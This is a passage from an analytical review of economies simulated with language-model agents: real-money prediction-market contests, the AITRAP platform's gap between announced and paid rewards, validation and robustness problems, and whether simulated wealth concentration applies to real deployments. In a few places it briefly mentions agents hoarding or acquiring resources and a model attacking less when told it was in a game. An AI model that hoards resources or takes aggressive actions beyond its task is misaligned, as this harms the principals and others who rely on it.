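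A longer contest used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. Every model lost money, with returns between −16.0 and −30.8 per cent. Returns in that range leave the final balances close together, with a Gini coefficient of at most 0.05.

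The rules may explain why this contest ended much more equally than Alpha Arena. No model could put more than 15 per cent of its account into one market or borrow to bet more, so no single bet could ruin it or put it far ahead. The two contests also differed in their models, assets and dates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of exchange also mattered. From February, the same six models also traded with real money on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they lost an average of 1.1 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent on Kalshi. This gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst models on Kalshi. However, the Polymarket trial covered about four weeks, compared with eight on Kalshi, and the models could search the whole exchange instead of choosing from a fixed list of 29 series of markets, as they did on Kalshi.

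Unlike the participants in Project Deal, these traders could reinvest their winnings. A 10 per cent gain would be worth $1,223 to Alpha Arena's winner and $413 to the model in last place. Reinvestment makes an account grow only if returns are positive, and the average return on Kalshi was negative. At that rate, a model with twice the money would have lost twice as much.

The models did not compete for one another's money in either contest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that their agents' trades were too small to move prices, so the losses went to outside traders and fees. Successful models also could not attract new funds. Prediction Arena's rules barred agents from acquiring outside capital or transferring money between accounts. In a real investment market, clients might move their savings to the model with the best record, and its share of all the money could then grow even if it stopped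 beating the others.

Under these rules, the contests also can't measure how inclined the agents are to acquire resources, because their job was to make money and they were allowed to get it only by trading.

Using real money may affect the models' behaviour less than it affects the people who own the money. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contest that began in November 2025, with live US share prices and $10,000 of simulated money per agent. An account that small would hardly affect prices even if the money were real, so simulated money may be nearly as useful for testing a trading strategy, although it can't be used to study how an owner would react to losing half of their real money.

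### A public platform that changed its rules

AITRAP, a public platform that opened in October 2026, lets agents earn credits for reasoning. Each of its 22 seats runs a different language model. An agent posts reasoning on a problem, and others can extend it, branch from it or combine it with other posts. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* covers the platform's first nine days, in which the agents produced about 96,000 posts. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, built and runs the platform. This gave the study full access to the data but is also a conflict of interest.

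On 19 October, the four most active of the platform's 22 seats had 97.2 per cent of its activity score. Six days later, the top four had 49.4 per cent, or 56.7 per cent if some seats are counted as one participant, and the top ten had about 92 per cent. Activity had therefore spread from four seats to about ten.

The Gini coefficient also fell. A top-four share of 97.2 per cent among 22 seats implies a Gini of at least 0.972 − 4/22 = 0.79, and the measured value on 25 October was 0.577. The figures don't show whether the same four seats remained the top four.

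On 19 October, the platform replaced daily tax rates that ran from 0 to 98 per cent with rates from 25 to 75 per cent. Two days later, it raised the rewards for some kinds of post and, at the same time, changed the code that some agents used to choose their actions. Until then, that code had favoured extending existing lines of reasoning. The fall in concentration may therefore be due to the taxes, the rewards, the new code or a combination, and Lei and co-author Lei Chang do not attribute it to any one of them. The new tax was lighter on the highest earners and heavier on the lowest, so it is unlikely to explain the fall on its own.

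An early post on the platform can keep adding to its author's activity score, because a post gains score when others build on it. One post with about 5,960 continuations had a score nearly equal to that number. Writing a popular post raised a seat's score far more than posting often. On 25 October, one seat had a score of 7,782 from eight posts, while another had 178 from 3,533 posts. This resembles the songs that became popular because they were already popular, but the study doesn't test whether a post's existing popularity attracted the agents that extended it.

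AITRAP also paid different rewards from those it announced. The announcement promised a tenfold reward, or 200 credits, for continuing a deep line of reasoning. In the code, the bonus was 180 credits and had four conditions. Only 36 of the 354 posts that met all four conditions earned the bonus, so the average across the 354 was about 18 credits. None of the 301 posts that no other agent later extended received it. Of the 53 that another agent did extend, 17 did not receive it either, for reasons the study could not establish.

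This gap makes it risky to infer what agents want from what they do. Even a greedy agent could sensibly ignore a 200-credit reward if experience had taught it that the reward was worth about 18 on average, so ignoring it wouldn't show a lack of interest in credits. An agent might also pursue a reward eagerly only because it believed the announcement, which could make it look greedier than it is.

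The payment rule on a live platform can change without notice, whereas in an ordinary simulation the researcher can read it in the code. From 28 November, AITRAP's records showed a base reward of 100 credits for every type of post, while its public rules still listed different amounts.

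## What must hold before a simulated result applies to real deployments

Researchers can isolate causes in a simulation because they control its rules. But they get this control by leaving out much of what surrounds a real agent, such as owners, new competitors and tax authorities.

### What a simulation can establish

A single simulation run can disprove a claim that something is impossible. Wealth becomes skewed in basic Sugarscape, which has no banks, inheritance or monopolies, so skewed wealth doesn't require them. Borah's games show that copies of one model can destroy a shared pool once one of them has the right to empty it. Neither result shows how likely the same outcome is in a real economy.

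*Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2005) gives this use of simulation a logical basis. A program calculates each state of the world from the one before, so every run is a deduction from the rules and the starting values. This holds even when the program uses random numbers, because they come from a formula that gives the same sequence for the same seed. A run of Sugarscape therefore proves that its particular rules and starting values lead to the resulting distribution.

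The proof is less informative when the agents are language models. A reader can check Sugarscape's rules line by line, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that a language-model agent's decisions come from model weights that researchers can't inspect.

Simulations also let researchers intervene on individuals. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein recalls that equations could estimate how many people needed a COVID-19 vaccine for herd immunity, but could not show how to persuade frightened individuals to accept one. With a model that represents individuals, researchers can at least test changes to their information or rules. Zhang and Shang did this when they took away an elected leader's power to assign work and kept everything else the same.

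Some tests would be harmful or impossible outside a simulation. For example, nobody could give all the paid work in a real city to one AI system to see who loses out. Han and colleagues propose using simulated economies to look for manipulation, collusion and cascading failure before deploying agents.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein wants more from a simulation than proof that something can happen. To explain a pattern such as skewed wealth, he argues, one must show how plausible individuals following plausible local rules could arrive at it in a reasonable time. It isn't enough to show that nobody would want to leave the pattern once they were in it, which is how much of game theory explains things. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", or in logical notation:

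∀x (¬Gx → ¬Ex)

Epstein argues that nobody has explained a pattern until someone has grown it in a simulation, but he explicitly rejects the converse, that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. A model of the ancient Anasazi might reproduce their settlements with agents that stumble backward and blindfolded, and no archaeologist would accept that as the explanation.

The main objection is that many different rules can produce the same pattern. Epstein accepts this and gives skewed wealth as an example in *Inverse Generative Social Science*. A set of rules that produces a pattern is a candidate explanation for it, and choosing between candidates takes further evidence.

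Two invented economies show why the choice matters. In both, 3 per cent of agents drop out each step, whatever their wealth, and newcomers replace them. In the first, newcomers start with nothing and every agent saves one unit a step. In the second, newcomers start with one unit and every agent's wealth grows by 2 per cent a step. The figures apply to a very large population and very short steps.

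| | Saving a fixed amount | Compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share held by the richest 1% | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Gini after halving the saving or growth rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The Gini coefficient can't distinguish the two economies, but they respond differently to the same kind of policy. In one, halving what everyone saves shrinks all holdings in proportion and leaves inequality unchanged, while in the other, halving the growth rate cuts the Gini by more than half. Anyone who chose the wrong model would therefore give bad policy advice, even though the model matched the data.

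Epstein's test for a skewed distribution also does not depend on which agents are rich. In his example, three agents hold 3, 2 and 1 units, and a model succeeds if it produces any of the six ways of assigning those amounts. An economy whose agents swap places every day would pass, and so would one where the same agent is always the richest. Epstein notes that the method extends to sequences of patterns over time. This would show whether the same agents stay rich if the target specified what each agent held at each date.

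Data on movement between wealth groups can rule out some candidate mechanisms. Benhabib and Bisin (2018), in *Skewed Wealth Distributions*, sort economists' theories by the mechanism that produces the skew. Bisin's research page, *Wealth Inequality*, summarises a study in which matching both the US wealth distribution and people's movement within it took three factors: skewed earnings, saving rates that differ with wealth, and returns that vary randomly between people. Basic Sugarscape has no equivalent of the random returns, because stored sugar earns no return.

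Even a model fitted to real data can have many alternatives. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* describes an automated search for alternative agent rules in one such model, which simulates alcohol use. The search found many sets of rules with different trade-offs. Grüne-Yanoff (2007), in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, concludes that artificial societies often provide only potential explanations, because researchers have not validated the models or cannot.

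### Checks against real data

Benhabib and Bisin report that wealth distributions have thick upper tails across countries and periods, with the very richest holding large shares. Sugarscape reproduces the skew but not the thick tail. EconAgent kept inflation and unemployment within believable ranges, but this is a weak test because many wrong models could do the same. Han and colleagues surveyed such systems and found few that stay aligned with real data or have validated economic mechanisms.

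Repeating a human experiment with language models gives a sharper test. In the song experiment, inequality rose 70 per cent more among language models than among people when social influence was weak, but only 12 per cent more when it was strong. The models got the direction of the effect right both times but exaggerated its size, greatly so under weak influence.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. They assessed whether each study's checks concerned the mechanism or outcome the model was meant to inform, whether those checks used human data or experimental benchmarks, and whether the results held over several runs.

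Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 relied mainly on them. Some had a language model make these judgments. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models. But these comparisons often didn't test the behavior being studied. For example, a study of how a platform's algorithm affects its users might check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, when it needed to check whether the simulated users share and respond like real ones.

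Most of the studies also drew their conclusions from a single run, partly because repeated runs are expensive. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation in which 100 agents each make ten model calls per step for 100 steps, with 100 tokens in and 100 out per call. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the full GPT-4.1. Varying two settings over ten values each, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. They give the second figure as half a million dollars, which doesn't follow from their own prices.

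The review itself has limits, since one person classified all the studies and the search ended in March 2025. The preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, was harsher than the published version and stated that none of the studies had done the necessary sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results depend on the settings.

It also covers only simulations of people. A researcher studying how AI agents behave can run the same model that companies deploy and needn't show that it resembles a human. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that most relevant studies find less variety of behaviour among language-model agents than among people. That is a flaw in a simulation of a human town, but a real market of AI agents may show the same lack of variety. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, want researchers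 to study agent societies in their own right. The simulated surroundings and the agents' instructions must still resemble those in the deployment.

### Small changes in wording

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how much the layout of instructions can matter even when their meaning stays the same. Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. Ye and colleagues described every agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. They changed only the layout of that description, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

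GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often when given the bulleted description than when given the prose one. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test of DeepSeek alone would have suggested that layout doesn't matter.

GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperates. Agents given a table earned 2.00 points a round more than agents given prose. Cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible gap. The agents given a table must have defected in practically every round, and those given prose in practically none. Someone who didn't know the layouts differed might have attributed the gap to greed in one group and generosity in the other.

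Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the strength of the claim. An exploratory claim, such as "a few agents can end up with most of the energy", needs only modest checks that it isn't the product of one prompt, seed or model. A claim about why this happens needs tests that vary the agents, their memory and their surroundings. A claim that guides policy needs the most testing. They acknowledge that no study can test everything. In their results, changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect, so other variations may be better places to start.

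Some of the accumulation studies do fairly well by this standard. Regmi and colleagues reran their simulated town with a second model and matching seeds, and Zhang and Shang replaced political terms with neutral symbols. Neither study tested enough models to support a claim about language-model agents in general.

### How separate the agent economy is

Passing these tests makes a result reliable inside the simulation. Whether it applies to real deployments depends partly on what can pass between the agent economy and the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes agent economies along two dimensions. The first is whether someone designed the economy intentionally or it emerged as people adopted agents. The second is permeability, which is how easily events inside the agent economy affect the human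 economy and vice versa.

The Pokhara town is intentional and almost impermeable, since its rupees never leave the program. Project Deal was intentional but partly permeable, because real belongings changed hands. Tomašev and colleagues expect the real agent economy to be emergent and highly permeable unless someone intervenes, the opposite of most of the simulations on both counts. They argue that no single company or government can change this, because permeability results from everyone's choices together.

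A simulation closed off from the outside economy may understate concentration because it leaves out investors who would put money into a successful agent business. It may also overstate concentration, since it leaves out people who would switch to another seller, rescue the losers or start a rival. Nor can it show harm to outsiders. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy, and compare it to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. They suggest partly insulating the human economy by giving agents a separate currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money.

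### Owners and unequal access to agents

Agents in a simulation usually keep what they gain. A deployed agent's gains belong to its principal, who may spend, save or reinvest them. If principals regularly take the profits out, a simulation in which agents reinvest everything overstates how fast the agents' holdings grow. But it can understate concentration among people, because one principal may own thousands of agents that the simulation would treat as separate owners.

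Lee and colleagues say that a real agent society needs individual objectives (the agent's own or its user's), shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions. They find that existing systems have only some of these. Economic simulations give agents competing goals but tend to be small and tightly constrained. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large, but its public records don't show how much of the activity comes from the agents rather than from their users' instructions. An observer therefore can't tell whether an agent that gathers resources there has its own tendency to do so or was told to by its user.

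Principals also differ in the agents they can get. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) divides these differences into availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality and quantity. It also distinguishes access to a model from access to a working agent, which needs good supporting software as well. Most simulations give each participant exactly one agent and give every agent the same model and software. This removes all three differences and biases the result towards equality.

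The number of deals may matter as much as the size of an agent's advantage in each one. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain far more often than people could, and they cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals. Suppose the better of two agents gains an average of $2.50 per deal over the other, but luck moves each result up or down by about $10. The probability that the better agent is ahead is about 69 per cent after four deals and over 99 per cent after 100, because its average lead grows in proportion to the number of deals, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A simulation with only a handful of trades would therefore make an unequal market look like a fair one in which some agents were lucky.

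*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies: basic agent services for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely, though. It also argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. A simulation without platforms would miss that benefit, and so might make agents look worse for equality than they are.

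### Entry, exit and copying

If new sellers cannot enter a simulated market, the seller that always answers first keeps its 93 per cent of sales, because its high profits cannot attract a competitor with an equally fast agent. Leaving out entry therefore tends to overstate how long a leader stays ahead, while leaving out exit can understate it, since the customers of a real company that fails may move to the largest survivor.

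New entrants don't always lower the Gini coefficient. Suppose four agents hold 10 units each, and four newcomers arrive with 1 unit each. The Gini rises from 0 to 0.41, while the largest agent's share falls from 25 to 23 per cent. Someone who looked only at the Gini would conclude that competition had made the economy more concentrated.

The effect of copying agents is harder to judge because most of the simulations don't allow it. The owner of a successful agent can start a hundred copies if there is enough demand and computing power, whereas a successful shopkeeper can't be in a hundred places. If one company controls the best agent, a simulation without copying understates how quickly that company could grow. But it overstates how long the lead would last if anyone can rent the same model, because copying helps rivals catch up.

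When every simulated agent runs on the same model, a tendency to hoard appears in all of them at once. A real market with several competing models would be more varied, so the simulation may exaggerate the combined effect of hoarding. It may also hide inequality, because no agent has a weaker model than the others.

### Law, tax and spending limits

Few simulated agents pay tax, face competition law or need approval for a large purchase. Simulations that leave out these constraints generally overstate accumulation. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and earns 5 per cent a round on the money it invests. If it reinvests everything, it has $11,467 after 50 rounds. If its owner never lets it invest more than $1,000 at a time, it has $3,500, because its wealth grows by a fixed $50 a round instead of compounding, even though its skill and goal are unchanged.

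Lee and colleagues suggest such limits for platforms where the agents of well-off users might take most of the appointments or bidding opportunities. Rules can also protect those already ahead, for example when only a large company can afford a licence. The written rules may differ from those in force, as AITRAP's announced rewards differed from its actual ones. The safest course is to simulate the rules that a platform enforces, including their gaps.

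### Run length and the model's view of its situation

A short simulation can overstate how persistent wealth rankings are and miss the effects of compounding. The Pokhara town's wealth ranking looked almost fixed after two weeks but loosened over the following months. An agent whose wealth grows 2 per cent a week faster than a rival's is only 4 per cent ahead after two weeks, which is easy to mistake for luck. It has 1.7 times as much after 26 weeks and nearly eight times as much after two years. The number of chances to reinvest matters more than the number of days, so a day of very fast trading could reveal more than a month in a slow town.

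If the prompt suggests a story of survival and rivalry and the model acts it out, the simulation may overstate how many resources the same model would take in an office. A simulation can also understate this, since GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game. Ye and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated more when the instructions described the same payoffs in moral terms.

Larooij and Törnberg raise a related problem they call data leakage. Language models are trained on the social science literature, so a familiar result may come from memory rather than from the agents' interaction. A model trained on descriptions of Sugarscape might choose actions that fit the known result, in which a few agents end up rich. This would bias a simulation towards the best-known outcome, which for artificial economies is probably concentration. Unfamiliar settings with neutral names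 would reduce the risk.

### Two opposite conclusions

Simulations may overstate concentration because they leave out new competitors, regulators and owners who spend the profits. They may also understate it, because most leave out substantial reinvestment, copying and millions of transactions a day. Sceptics and people more worried about concentration therefore disagree about which omissions have the larger effect.

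The compounding economy from earlier in this section gives a rough way to compare them. If holdings grow at a rate g and newcomers replace agents at a higher rate d, then

G = 1 / (2d/g − 1)

Reinvestment and copying raise g. Taxes and spending limits lower it, and competition that drives out established agents raises d.

| Growth rate per step | Replacement rate per step | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
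| 2% | 3% | 0.50 |
| 2.5% | 3% | 0.71 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.33 |
| 2.5% | 4% | 0.45 |

Adding half a percentage point of growth raises the Gini from 0.50 to 0.71, while adding a full point of replacement instead lowers it to 0.33. Both changes together give 0.45, so a simulation that left out both would be nearly right by accident. If growth reaches the replacement rate, the formula no longer applies and wealth keeps concentrating for as long as the economy runs.

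The real economy is far more complicated than this formula, but researchers could measure both rates among deployed agents. They would need to know how much of an agent's profit goes back into its business, what that money earns, and how often new agents displace the leaders.
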